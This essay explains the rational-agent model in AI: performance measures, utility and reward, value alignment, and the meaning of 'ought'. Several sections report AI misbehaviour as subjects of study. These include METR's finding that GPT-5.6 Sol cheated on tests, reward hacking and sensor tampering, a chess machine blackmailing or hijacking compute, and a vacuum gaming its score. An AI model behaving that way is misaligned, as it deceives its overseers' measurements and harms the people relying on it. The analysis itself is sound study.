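# Performance Measures, Rationality and the Moral "Ought" in Rational-Agent Models

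## The rational-agent model in artificial intelligence

The rational-agent model is a general way to describe artificial intelligence (AI) systems and grade what they do. In this model, a system is an agent, meaning something that receives information about its surroundings and acts on them, and it is rational if it acts to get the best result it can expect. The standard statement of the model is in a university textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (4th ed., 2020; first published 1995). Russell and Norvig write that a rational agent "does the right thing", and they define it by what it should do. Moral philosophers also use "right" and "should" about people, and it is not obvious how much the two uses have in common.

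In *What Is AI?*, a section of the fourth edition's first chapter, Russell and Norvig classify the aims of AI research by whether the standard is human performance or ideal rationality, and by whether the focus is thought or behaviour. Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a computer passes if an interrogator cannot tell its written answers from a person's, concerns human behaviour. Cognitive scientists who model the steps people take to solve problems study human thought, while the logical tradition that goes back to Aristotle concerns rational thought. The goal of the rational-agent approach is rational behaviour.

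Russell and Norvig say this last approach has two advantages. It is more general than the logical one, because correct inference is only one way of acting well. Recoiling from a hot stove, for example, is a reflex that usually works better than careful deliberation. The approach's standard is also "mathematically well defined and completely general", so engineers can often use it to derive designs that provably meet it. Russell and Norvig call the approach the "standard model" and find the same pattern in related fields. Control engineers minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise a loss function, and economists model a decision maker who maximises utility.

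### Agents, percepts and policies

The third edition's chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A person has eyes and ears for sensors, and hands, legs and a voice for actuators. A robot may have cameras and motors. A software agent receives keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and acts by writing to a screen, a file or the network.

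The definition is deliberately broad. Russell and Norvig offer it as a tool for analysing systems, and they admit that one could view even a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4", though this would be of little use. In the first edition, *Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 1995) applied the word to a clock, which perceives nothing and whose right action is to move its hands properly. Calling something an agent in this sense therefore makes no claim about whether it has a mind.

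A percept is what the agent perceives at one instant, and its percept sequence is the complete history of what it has perceived. The agent's action can depend on that whole history, but not on anything it has not perceived. The agent function, f : P* → A, maps every possible percept sequence to an action, where P* is the set of percept sequences and A is the set of actions. One can picture it as a table, usually infinite. Russell and Norvig distinguish the function from the agent program, the software that produces the behaviour, because different programs can implement the same function.

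AI researchers also use the term "policy" for a rule that specifies the agent's action in every situation. If "situation" means everything the agent has perceived so far, a policy is the same as an agent function.

The book's running example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. The cleaner perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. One simple policy is to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. Many other policies are possible, and Russell and Norvig ask which is right and what makes an agent "good or bad, intelligent or stupid".

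### The performance measure and the definition

Russell and Norvig judge an agent by what happens in its environment. The agent's actions take the environment through a sequence of states, and a performance measure scores any such sequence by how desirable it is. A designer usually devises the measure to suit the task. It applies to states of the environment, not to the agent's opinion of its own performance, because an agent that graded itself could reach a perfect score by deceiving itself. Russell and Norvig remark that humans are notorious for this kind of self-deception, deciding that they never wanted a prize they failed to win.

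What is rational at a given moment then depends on the performance measure, the agent's prior knowledge, the actions open to it and its percept sequence to date. A rational agent, whatever it has perceived so far, "should select an action that is expected to maximize its performance measure", judging by those percepts and by its built-in knowledge. As a formula:

π* = argmax_π E[ M(s₀, s₁, …, s_T) | e, K, π ]

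The symbols have these meanings:

- s₀, s₁, …, s_T are the states of the environment, from the start to the last moment that counts, T.
- M is the performance measure. It takes the whole sequence of states and returns one number.
- e is the percept sequence so far, and K is the agent's built-in knowledge.
- π is a policy, drawn from those that the agent's available actions allow.
- E[ … | … ] is the expected value: the average of M over all the state sequences that might occur, each weighted by its probability given e, K and the choice of π.
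- argmax_π picks out the policy for which that average is highest. This policy is π*, and π*(e) is the action the agent should take now. If several policies tie, any of them will do.

The vacuum world illustrates the formula. Suppose M awards one point for each clean square at each time step, over a life of 1,000 steps. Clean squares stay clean, and the agent knows the layout but not where the dirt is. Russell and Norvig claim that the policy above is rational under these conditions, and they leave the proof as an exercise. To prove it, suppose the agent starts in A. If both squares are dirty, it sucks, moves and sucks again, which earns one point after each of the first two steps and two points after each of the other 998, or 1,998 in all. If only B is dirty, the total is 1,999, and in the two remaining cases it is 2,000. No policy could beat any of these totals, and the same reasoning applies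 if the agent starts in B. Therefore no policy has a higher expected score, whatever the probabilities of the starting cases. If the four cases are equally likely, the expected score is 1,999.25.

M could also subtract one point for every move. If both squares start dirty, the same agent keeps moving between them after they are clean, makes 998 moves and ends with 1,000 points. An agent that stopped once both squares were clean would make one move and end with 1,997. Because "rational" here always means "rational relative to M", the first agent was rational under the old measure and is irrational under the new one, although its behaviour and surroundings have not changed.

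Russell and Subramanian give a closely related formal definition in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They score each history of states with a function U, average an agent function's scores over a set of possible environments, and call the agent function with the highest average perfectly rational. The probabilities in this average are the designer's, spread over the environments the agent might meet, whereas the textbook's definition refers to the agent's own evidence and knowledge. They also call U a utility function, although they place it outside the agent. In the textbook, a utility function is inside the agent, which uses it to compare outcomes, and it may or may not agree with the performance measure.

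### Expected and actual performance

The word "expected" in the definition separates rationality from omniscience. Russell and Norvig illustrate this with a first-person story. The narrator sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées, checks that there is no traffic, and starts to cross. Before he reaches the other side, a cargo door falls off an airliner at 33,000 feet and flattens him. Crossing was rational because it had the best expected result on the evidence he had, even though the actual result was terrible. In the 1995 text, they add that a pedestrian with radar for falling doors, or a steel cage strong enough to repel them, would have been more successful but no more rational.

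Russell and Norvig settle on expected performance partly out of fairness, since "we cannot blame an agent" for overlooking what it could not perceive. Their main reason is practical. If the specification demanded the action that turns out best after the fact, no engineer could build an agent to meet it unless the agent could foresee the future.

An agent cannot excuse a blunder by keeping itself ignorant, because the definition of rationality requires it to gather information and learn from what it perceives. Russell and Norvig argue that someone who steps into a busy road without looking acts irrationally, even though they have no percept of the oncoming truck. The person's background knowledge already makes crossing blind too risky, and looking first is an available action with a higher expected score.

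Working out the best action takes time, and the world changes in the meantime, so no real machine can be perfectly rational except in trivial environments. Russell and Subramanian therefore proposed bounded optimality, which requires only that an agent run the program whose behaviour, including any delays, has the highest expected score among those its machine can run.

### The wording of successive editions

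The mathematics has changed little since 1995, but the language around it has shifted.

| Edition | Heading of the section | How the text explains "the right thing" |
|---|---|---|
| First (1995) | "How agents should act" | The action that will make the agent most successful |
| Third (2010) | "Good behavior: the concept of rationality" | An answer found "by considering the consequences of the agent's behavior" |
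| Fourth (2020) | "Good behavior: the concept of rationality" | AI "has generally stuck to one notion called consequentialism" |

The first edition has the most openly prescriptive wording. Besides the heading and the remark about blame, it includes Russell and Norvig's observation that specifying "which action an agent ought to take" for every percept sequence provides a design for an ideal agent. The "ought" here is part of an engineering specification. By the third edition (2010), the heading is approving rather than prescriptive, and they present their appeal to consequences as an age-old answer to an age-old question, though the definition retains "should" throughout.

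In the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig kept the newer heading and gave the old answer a name from moral philosophy, consequentialism. *Intelligent Agents*, a reader's online summary of the chapter, copies the passage, in which they write that moral philosophers have developed several notions of the "right thing" and that AI has generally stuck to the consequentialist one, which evaluates an agent's behaviour by its consequences. A second set of notes, *Russell Norvig Chapter 02*, paraphrases the passage to the same effect. In the first chapter, they define the right thing more simply, by "the objective that we provide to the agent".

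Other writers on agents use similar language. The textbook chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* states, "We judge an agent by its actions", and treats intelligence as making "appropriate" choices given the agent's perceptual and computational limits. Lawyers have also adopted this vocabulary. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) uses Russell and Norvig's definition of a rational agent, specifies that "rational" means rational within bounds, and adds that programmers determine what the right thing is when they set the objective.

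Russell and Subramanian trace the classical idea of perfect rationality to Aristotle's ethics, early work on choice under uncertainty and the utilitarianism of John Stuart Mill. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, turned it into the mathematical theory of decision that AI researchers inherited. This history helps to explain why the vocabularies of AI and ethics resemble each other, but it does not settle whether the words still mean the same thing in both fields.

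### Terms from moral philosophy

Three distinctions help in reading these passages. The first is between descriptive statements, which report how things are, and normative statements, which state or imply a standard that something can meet or fail. "Most drivers on this road exceed the limit" is descriptive, and "drivers on this road should keep to the limit" is normative. Moral standards are only one kind of standard, since grammar and chess also have standards.

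Research on rationality includes both descriptive and normative work. The economist Herbert Simon studied decision makers who stop deliberating once they find an option that is good enough. Russell and Subramanian grant that his results help describe real decision makers, but find in them no general account of how a limited agent should decide. In the textbook model, the agent function is a descriptive table of what the agent does, while the definition of a rational agent is normative, because an agent can fall short of it and still be an agent.

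Normative words are either evaluative or deontic. Evaluative words such as "good", "better" and "desirable" express rankings, including rankings of things that nobody did, as a mild winter may be better than a harsh one. Deontic words such as "right", "ought" and "permissible" express verdicts on actions, as in "you ought to return the umbrella you borrowed". The 1995 heading is deontic and its replacement is evaluative. The definition is both, since the performance measure ranks sequences of states by desirability, and Russell and Norvig go from that ranking to what the agent should do.

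Consequentialists in ethics take the same step from the best to the right. The teaching notes *do the ends justify the means?* define the right action as the available action that would lead to the best outcome, and identify it with what one ought to do. Deontologists reject this step and hold that an action is right if it accords with a moral rule, while virtue ethicists look to what a virtuous person would do. Read literally, the definition in the notes depends on the actual outcome, so crossing the Champs-Élysées was wrong, whereas it was right by Russell and Norvig's definition.

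Consequentialism is a family of theories. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) sets out how they can differ on whether intended consequences matter as well as actual ones, whose lives count, and how far into the future to look. Utilitarianism is the consequentialist theory that ranks outcomes by the happiness or well-being they contain. Suppose a museum can either preserve a painting nobody will ever see again or give its staff a slightly better lunch. A utilitarian chooses the lunch, while a consequentialist who thinks beauty is valuable in itself may choose the painting.

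Writers on AI sometimes treat consequentialism and utilitarianism as the same thing. *Responsible Autonomy* (2017), a paper on ethical deliberation by AI systems, includes a table that equates the best consequences with those in which happiness is greatest. The textbook model is not utilitarian in that sense, since M in the vacuum world counts clean squares and takes no account of happiness. The model shares with consequentialism the form of its reasoning, which goes from a ranking of outcomes to a choice of action, whatever M measures.

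In the third edition, Russell and Norvig use an automated taxi as an example and suggest a performance measure that covers safety, speed, legality, passenger comfort and profit. By their definition of a rational agent, the taxi should take whichever action has the highest expected score on that measure. Is this the same "should" that people use when they tell a human driver not to endanger the passengers, or does it mean only that the action has the highest expected score?

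## What a performance measure states, and who states it

Somebody has to write the scoring rule before anyone can work out which action has the highest expected score. For the taxi, that person must decide whether saving a few minutes is worth a small extra risk of a collision, and facts about roads and engines can't settle that. A performance measure is therefore a value judgement. It ranks the possible histories of an environment from better to worse, and the definition of a rational agent takes that ranking as given.

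In the 1995 chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig insist that the ranking come from an objective measure "imposed by some authority", which they identify as "we as outside observers". "Objective" here means only that the standard does not depend on the agent's opinion of itself. The observers still choose the standard, and they could choose a different one. For a vacuum cleaner, they suggest measuring the amount of dirt cleaned up in an eight-hour shift, then add electricity use and noise. They also jokingly suggest giving the highest marks to a machine that cleans quietly and efficiently and still finds time to go windsurfing at the weekend. The definition of rationality works equally well with any of these measures. The period measured also matters, since measuring only the first hour would favour machines that start fast and then do little.

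In later editions, the authority is usually the designer. The online summary of the fourth edition's chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, also mentions the ultimate user, "whose preferences matter", and notes that the designer may not know who that is or how to write the measure correctly. On this account, the designer writes the measure on the user's behalf. Other people may have preferences that nobody records. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl point out in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that computer scientists' theory of agents concentrates on the user, whereas the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, also considers third parties. For example, a taxi company's engineers may write a measure with passengers in mind, but it will also affect how closely the cars pass cyclists, who had no say in it.

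An agent usually does not set its own performance measure. A person can set standards for herself, but someone else normally sets a machine's. The textbook definition refers to "its performance measure" only in the sense that the measure is used to judge the agent, as a driving test is used to judge a candidate. In the 1995 chapter, Russell and Norvig note that the goals by which they judge a design need not appear inside the agent, and that an agent can often score well without any explicit knowledge of the measure. Their example is a calculator's square-root function.

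### Two measures for one vacuum cleaner

The penalty for moving showed that a change of measure can reverse a verdict even when everyone agrees about what happened. In the third edition's *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig warn that with a rational agent "what you ask for is what you get". If the measure is the amount of dirt cleaned up in a shift, the machine can maximise it by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt back and cleaning again. The 1995 text explains that a designer might still choose such a measure because weighing dirt is easier than finding out how clean a floor is.

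A life of eight steps is long enough to show the effect. Each square is either clean or holds one unit of dirt. Both squares start dirty, and the cleaner starts in square A with an empty bin. At each step it can suck up one unit, dump one unit, move or wait. Agent P cleans both squares and then waits. Agent Q stays in A and alternates between sucking up the dirt and dumping it.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
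|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: action | suck | move | suck | wait | wait | wait | wait | wait | |
| P: dirt collected | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| P: clean squares | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Q: action | suck | dump | suck | dump | suck | dump | suck | dump | |
| Q: dirt collected | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Q: clean squares | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

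If the measure is dirt collected, Q scores 4 and P scores 2. No agent could score more than 4, because sucking leaves the square clean, and the machine then has to dump or move before it can collect more. If the measure is one point for each clean square after each step, P scores 14 and Q scores 4. The maximum is 14, because at most one square can be clean after each of the first two steps and at most two after each of the other six.

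Q is therefore rational only by the first measure, and P only by the second. The gap between their scores widens as the number of steps increases. Over 1,000 steps, Q collects 500 units of dirt and P collects 2, while P earns 1,998 points for clean squares and Q earns 500.

Most people would call the first measure a mistake, and they are probably right. But they know this because they know why people buy vacuum cleaners, which the measure leaves out. A firm that rents out cleaning machines and charges by the weight of dirt removed might be happy with Q, at least until customers noticed that their carpets weren't clean.

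A designer who adds the two scores together, with each unit of dirt collected worth w points, still has to choose w, which determines the best agent. Once both squares are clean, an agent can dump a unit of dirt and suck it up again, which loses one point for cleanliness and gains w points for collection. If w is less than 1, P is still the best agent. If w is greater than 1, the best agent cleans both squares and then fits in two rounds of dumping and sucking before time runs out. Its total is 12 + 4w, against 14 + 2w for P.

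### Adding up over time, people and risks

Russell and Norvig observe that even under the better measure, two machines can achieve the same average cleanliness although one does a mediocre job all the time and the other cleans energetically but takes long breaks. They call the choice between them "a deep philosophical question" and compare it with the choice between a reckless life of highs and lows and a safe but humdrum one. They also ask which economy is better, one where everyone is moderately poor or one where some people are rich and others have very little. They leave these questions "as an exercise for the diligent reader".

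A designer has to decide how to combine results for different people, because that decision can change which choices are rational. Suppose two tenants share a machine that can keep only one of their rooms clean at a time. Over eight steps, it could keep the first tenant's room clean throughout, for a result of (8, 0), or keep each room clean for four steps, for (4, 4). If the measure is the sum of the two numbers, both schedules score 8, and the textbook definition counts either choice as fully rational. If the measure is the smaller number, the schedules score 0 and 4, and only equal treatment is rational.

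The sum and the minimum can also disagree. Suppose a better machine could achieve (8, 2) by favouring the first tenant, while equal treatment still gave (4, 4). The unequal schedule then has a higher sum (10 against 8) but a lower minimum (2 against 4). This is a small version of the textbook's question about the two economies. A designer who uses the sum has answered that question in favour of the richer and less equal economy, perhaps without realising it.

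The taxi involves more conflicts of this kind. Besides safety, speed, comfort and profit, Russell and Norvig's full list of desirable qualities includes reaching the correct destination, saving fuel and sparing other drivers. They acknowledge that "some of these goals conflict, so tradeoffs will be required". The list also includes "minimizing violations of traffic laws", which means that violations can be weighed against the other goals. A designer could instead have forbidden violations outright, which would be a different value judgement.

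Safety cannot simply come first either. Russell and Norvig point out in the fourth edition that every road carries some risk, so a car with a strict goal of safety would have to stay in the garage. Any single score that covers both safety and time therefore implies a rate of exchange between them. With some invented figures, let the score be

M = −t − c·k

where t is the length of the trip in minutes, k is 1 if there is a crash and 0 if there is not, and c is the penalty for a crash. A fast route takes 20 minutes and has two chances in a million of a crash. A slow route takes 25 minutes and has one chance in a million. The expected scores are −20 − 0.000002c and −25 − 0.000001c, so the fast route is rational if c is below five million and the slow one if c is above it. Five million minutes is about nine and a half years. Whoever sets c is deciding whether it is worth more than nine and a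 half years of passengers' time to prevent one crash, and also whether a crash that injures a cyclist should carry the same penalty as one that injures a passenger.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Researchers who test AI systems have to make similar decisions when they turn behaviour into a score. METR, a non-profit research group, reports what it calls a 50% time horizon for each model. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes this as the estimated time a person would need for tasks that the AI agent completes half the time. A horizon of ten hours means that the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person ten hours, not that it can run for ten hours.

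To calculate the figure, METR has to decide how to count attempts in which an AI agent passes a test by cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, with four legitimate successes, four passes by cheating and two failures. If METR counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 40 per cent, and tasks of this length are beyond the model's 50% horizon. If it discards the cheating attempts, the rate is four out of six, or 67 per cent. If it counts them as successes, the rate is 80 per cent. Under either of the last two rules, the tasks are within the horizon.

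In June 2026, METR (2026) found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating. Its standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting cheating as success gave over 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

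The model's rank also depends on the rule. The lowest estimate puts it roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest would put it far ahead of Opus 4.6 and well above METR's lower bound of 16 hours for Mythos Preview.

Part of the uncertainty is statistical. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take 16 hours or more, so there is little evidence about tasks that long. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so it was not a neutral choice.

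Adding more long tasks would narrow the intervals, but it would not settle whether a solution that breaks the rules is a success, because that depends on what the score is for. An employer who wants the work done properly has good reason to count cheating as failure. Someone who wants to know what a model could achieve by any available means has some reason to look at the higher estimate as well, though METR's warning about reliability applies especially to that estimate.

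### Wants, measures, utility functions and rewards

Discussions of AI often use words such as "goal" and "objective" for four different things. The vacuum cleaner has, or could have, all four.

| | Where it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What people want | In the minds of the owner and anyone else affected | A clean, quiet flat with nothing broken |
| Performance measure | In a rule that an observer applies from outside | One point per clean square per step |
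| Utility function | Inside the agent's program | The number of clean squares on the machine's own map |
| Reward | In the signal from which the agent learns | A number from a dirt sensor after each step |

People's wants are broader and vaguer than any measure they write down. The owner of the flat never mentions the vase on the floor because it doesn't occur to her that the machine might break it. Russell and Norvig generally advise designers to base the measure on what they actually want in the environment, not on how they think the agent should behave. This advice deals with the dumping problem but not with the vase, since a designer can follow it and still leave things out.

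The online summary describes the utility function as "essentially an internalization of the performance measure". An agent that maximises its utility is rational by the external measure if the two agree. They can disagree even when the designer has copied the formula correctly. If the machine's map omits the space behind the sofa, dirt there lowers the machine's score on the measure but not its utility. Some agents have no utility function. The simple cleaner that sucks when the square is dirty and otherwise moves does not compare outcomes, but an observer can still score it.

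A reward is different again because the agent perceives it. According to the summary, an agent's percepts do not by themselves indicate success. A camera image of a dusty floor, for example, does not include a score. The designer has to supply a fixed standard that identifies part of the percept as a reward or a penalty, and the agent changes its behaviour in response.

In simple cases the rewards add up to the measure. If the measure is one point per clean square per step, the designer can give the agent those points at each step. The minimum rule for the two tenants can't be split into fixed rewards per step. Suppose the agent received a fixed reward a for each step with the first tenant's room clean and b for each step with the second's clean. The schedules (8, 0) and (0, 8) both score 0 on the minimum, so a and b would both have to be 0. Then (4, 4) would also earn 0, although it scores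 4. The designer would need to keep a running tally for each tenant and base the reward on those tallies.

Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, distinguishes an intention function i(s), which scores how well each state s of the environment matches what the designers intend, from a utility function u(s), which the agent tries to maximise. Ideally, u(s) = i(s) for every state. The danger is that a capable agent will find a state where u is very high and i is very low. Garcia calls this reward hacking when it happens because the designers gave the agent a poor proxy for their goal.

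This notation separates what the designers want from what drives the agent, but Garcia treats "utility function" and "reward function" as two names for u. The difference between the two functions matters for reward tampering, another failure on his list, in which an agent interferes with the sensor that supplies its reward. If u scores the actual state of the floor, covering the sensor does not raise u, so tampering helps only an agent that maximises the reward signal.

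The separation also helps when something goes wrong. Suppose the owner comes home to find the machine dumping dirt on the carpet. "The machine wanted to collect dirt" would be a poor description of any of the following three cases. If the measure was the weight of dirt collected, the machine did well by that measure, and the person who wrote it made the mistake. If the measure was clean squares but the reward came from a scale in the bin, the designer chose a sensible measure but trained the machine on something else. If the reward was right too, the machine may have learned a rule that worked where it was trained but fails in this flat.

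### The blue-minimizing robot

People readily assume that a machine has the same goal as whoever built it. In his 2011 blog post *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Scott Alexander imagines a robot that moves forward, sweeps its camera around, and fires a laser at anything in the image whose blue component exceeds a threshold. Someone watching it would be tempted to conclude that its goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the world.

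Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. Destroying the projector would get rid of the blue, but the robot ignores the projector and fires through the hologram every time it enters the room. If someone fits its camera with a colour-inverting lens, it shoots at yellow things instead, and neither resists the lens nor corrects for it. Alexander also gives the robot a side module with human-level intelligence that understands how holograms work. The robot carries on as before, because it is programmed to scan for blue and fire.

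Alexander traces the mistake to the name "blue-minimizing robot". He calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", and says that if there was a goal, it belonged to the people who had the robot built. He suggests they might be surgeons who mark cancer cells with a blue dye, or the US Department of Homeland Security, fighting terrorists who wear blue uniforms. The same program could serve either client. The surgeons would measure the robot's performance by the cancer cells destroyed and the department by the terrorists killed, but neither measure is in the code.

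Attributing the goal to the robot leads to bad predictions, as the projector example shows. Saying that the robot simply wants to destroy blue things also makes it easy to overlook the officials who judged that certain people in blue uniforms should die, and who could be asked to defend that judgement.

An observer can still apply the textbook definition. The department could score the robot by the number of intended targets it hits, and would find that it does well in the field and badly in the projector room. The robot might even be rational by that measure, if it never encountered a projector or an inverting lens and no other program would do better. It would still not have the department's goal. Under Russell and Norvig's definition, an agent can be rational by a measure without aiming at it.

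Even with a utility function, the robot would not have the department's goal. In the comments on the post, Wei Dai proposes a robot that behaves the same way but chooses its actions by their predicted results. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, and its utility function assigns negative value to blue ones. Wei Dai asks what this robot "actually wants", given that the real world is not such a grid. Another commenter replies that the robot could reduce the blue in its grid by using the laser or altering its camera, and that the two methods are equally valid unless the utility function also requires the grid to match reality. Altering the camera would not help the department, whose measure concerns people rather than cells in a grid.

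### The objection to a fixed objective

In the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig argue that rewriting a measure whenever the designer finds a fault in it is not enough in the long run. They object to the "standard model" itself, the approach their own book made familiar, because it assumes that people will give the machine a fully specified objective. Chess and shortest-path problems come with an objective built in, but driving doesn't. They doubt that anyone can settle in advance how much a self-driving car may annoy other drivers or how gently it should brake.

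Russell and Norvig use the term "value alignment problem" for the task of making the machine's objective agree with people's true preferences. In a laboratory, researchers who find that the objective is wrong can reset the system, correct the objective and try again. A system deployed in the outside world with a wrong objective may do harm before anyone corrects it. Russell and Norvig add that the more intelligent the system is, the worse the consequences will be.

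Russell and Norvig's example is chess, where the objective seems as clear as an objective can be. A machine that could reason and act beyond the board might try to win by blackmailing its opponent, bribing the audience to make rustling noises or hijacking extra computing power. Ruy López gave human players similar advice in 1561, telling them to place the board so that the sun was in the opponent's eyes. Russell and Norvig stress that the machine's behaviour would be "a logical consequence of defining winning as the sole objective", not a sign of unintelligence or insanity. The machine would meet their definition of rationality, so making it more rational would not prevent this behaviour.

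Russell and Norvig quote an earlier statement of this worry by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that people who use a machine they cannot interfere with should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". They also recall King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and regretted it when he touched his food and family.

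Russell and Norvig's remedy is to build machines that pursue people's objectives but are uncertain what those objectives are, rather than giving machines a definite objective. Such a machine has a reason to ask permission, to learn from what people do and to accept human control. They report a formal result that a machine has a positive incentive to let itself be switched off if, and only if, it is uncertain about the human objective.

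An example with invented numbers shows how the incentive arises. A cleaning robot is about to shampoo a rug. It assigns an 80 per cent probability to the rug being ordinary and 20 per cent to its being an antique. Shampooing an ordinary rug is worth 10 points to the owner, while shampooing an antique would ruin it and lose the owner 20 points. The robot can go ahead, switch itself off, or wait and let the owner decide.

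- Going ahead has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Switching itself off has a value of 0.
- If the robot waits and the owner knows which rug it is, she will allow the shampoo in the good case and switch the robot off in the bad one. The expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8.

Waiting is the best option. If the robot were certain that the rug was ordinary, it would gain nothing by waiting, because waiting and going ahead would both be worth 10. The value of waiting also depends on the owner's judgement. If she makes the wrong decision with probability q, whichever rug it is, waiting is worth 8 − 12q. Once q exceeds one third, this is less than the 4 that going ahead is worth, so a robot that maximises her expected benefit will go ahead without asking.

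People already handle incomplete instructions from each other. Desai and Riedl describe an assistant whose employer tells her at three in the afternoon to get a document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and then picks up the phone. She chooses a $150 courier although a cheaper service costs $75. Under agency law, she has authority to do this if she reasonably believes her employer has consented to it, and given the urgency she probably does. The law does not require the employer to write down a complete objective, but the assistant must put her employer's interests ahead of her own. Desai and Riedl argue that value alignment researchers should add duties of this kind to their standards for AI agents.

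Russell and Norvig admit that almost all the technical material in their fourth edition still belongs to the standard model, and that the alternative has difficulties of its own. People's choices are an unreliable guide to their preferences, because the mental process that turns preferences into choices is complex and hard to reverse. People may also lack consistent preferences, "either individually or as a group", and then it may be unclear what an AI system should do for them. Even if the two tenants each had perfectly consistent preferences, a machine that had learned those preferences exactly would still need a rule for choosing between (8, 2) and (4, 4), and their separate preferences do not determine that rule.

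## What "ought" means in the definition of a rational agent

In Russell and Norvig's definition, a rational agent *should* select the action with the highest expected score. Even once the measure is chosen, "should" needs explaining. It means nearly the same thing as "ought" here, and English speakers use both words for several kinds of claim. The table gives five of them, all about one robot taxi whose passenger has a train to catch.

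| Sense | Example | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | The taxi ought to be at the station by now. | What is likely on the evidence |
| Instrumental | To catch the 9.40, the taxi ought to take the ring road. | What best serves that end |
| Prudential | For its own good, the taxi ought to keep off salted roads. | What is good for the taxi itself |
| Functional | Being a taxi, it ought to take passengers where they ask to go. | What taxis are for |
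| Moral | The taxi ought to brake for the cyclist, whatever its owner wants. | What morality requires |

The prudential sentence is odd, because a taxi probably has no good of its own. If salt only rusts the bodywork and costs the owner money, the sentence is an instrumental claim about the owner's budget.

The predictive sense is easy to mistake for one of the others. In lecture slides, Condoravdi and van der Torre (2016) pair "He should be in his office by now", which is a guess, with "You should be in your office on time!", which is a demand. Vaesen (2006), in *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, separates the two senses by asking whether a failure would count against the thing. A pen ought to fall when dropped and ought to write, but only failing to write would make it a bad pen. The two senses can also conflict. A driver who finds that he has run down the battery by leaving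 his headlights on expects the car not to start, but he may still say that it ought to.

An engineer who watches a test drive and says "it should turn left here" could be predicting that the taxi will turn left or saying that left is the correct turn. If the taxi turns right, the engineer's forecast was wrong on the first reading, and the taxi's action was wrong on the second. The textbook "should" cannot be predictive, because then an agent that reliably chose badly would be doing what it should.

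### Kratzer's semantics

Many linguists think that "ought" has a single meaning in all these sentences. Their standard account comes largely from Angelika Kratzer, who set out its current version in *The Notional Category of Modality* (2012). The philosopher John Broome, in *A Linguistic Turn in the Philosophy of Normativity*, explains the idea by comparing "ought" with "she". The pronoun does not have a different meaning for every woman. It has one meaning, and the context determines whom the speaker is talking about. "Ought" likewise has one meaning, with two gaps for the context to fill:

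- The modal base is the set of possibilities under consideration, usually those compatible with the circumstances.
- The ordering source is the standard that ranks those possibilities, such as the law, politeness, somebody's wishes or what normally happens.

"It ought to be that p" is true if p holds in all the highest-ranked possibilities. Broome's example is "You ought to thank the cashier for the receipt she has just given you". The possibilities are those in which you have just received a receipt, and they are ranked by politeness. You thank the cashier in all the politest ones, so the sentence is true.

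The taxi example shows what happens when the standard changes. Suppose the train leaves in 15 minutes. The taxi can drive at the speed limit and arrive in 17 minutes, break the limit and arrive in 14, or wait ten minutes, then drive at the limit and arrive in 27.

- If traffic law supplies the ranking, driving at once and waiting first tie for the top place. The taxi keeps to the limit in both, so it ought to keep to the limit. It isn't true that it ought to set off at once, because it doesn't do so in both.
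- If the passenger's wish to catch the train supplies the ranking, speeding comes first, so the taxi ought to speed.
- Suppose the performance measure deducts one point per minute and ten points for speeding. The scores are −17, −24 and −27, so the taxi ought to set off at once and keep to the limit.

All these claims can be true together, because the speakers use different rankings. They can also be false for different reasons. The encyclopedia entry *Modality and Language* gives the example of the claim that Robin has to pay a fine for double parking, which is false if Robin did not double park or if the bylaws do not require a fine. Someone who disputes what the taxi ought to do may therefore be disputing the facts or the standard. Better sensors can help only with the facts.

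Russell and Norvig's definition fits this pattern if the speaker ranks each possibility by the *expected* score, on the performance measure M, of the policy that the agent follows in it. The ranking therefore includes a decision about how to handle risk. The taxi in the earlier example could take a fast route in 20 minutes or a slow one in 25, with a small risk of a crash on each. If the speaker ranked possibilities by their actual scores, the best one would be that the taxi takes the fast route and doesn't crash, so "the taxi ought to take the fast route" would be true however heavily the designer penalised crashes.

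Broome thinks the standard account has a deeper fault. It implies that if an act is necessary for someone to do everything they ought to do, they ought to do that act. Under the international collision regulations, the master of a ship that meets another head-on ought to turn to starboard, and ought not to turn to starboard without sounding one short blast. On the standard account, he therefore ought to sound the blast. But if he is going to hold his course, the blast would give a false and dangerous signal. The textbook formula raises a similar difficulty because it selects a complete policy. One step of the best policy may be the worst thing an agent can do if it won't carry out the rest.

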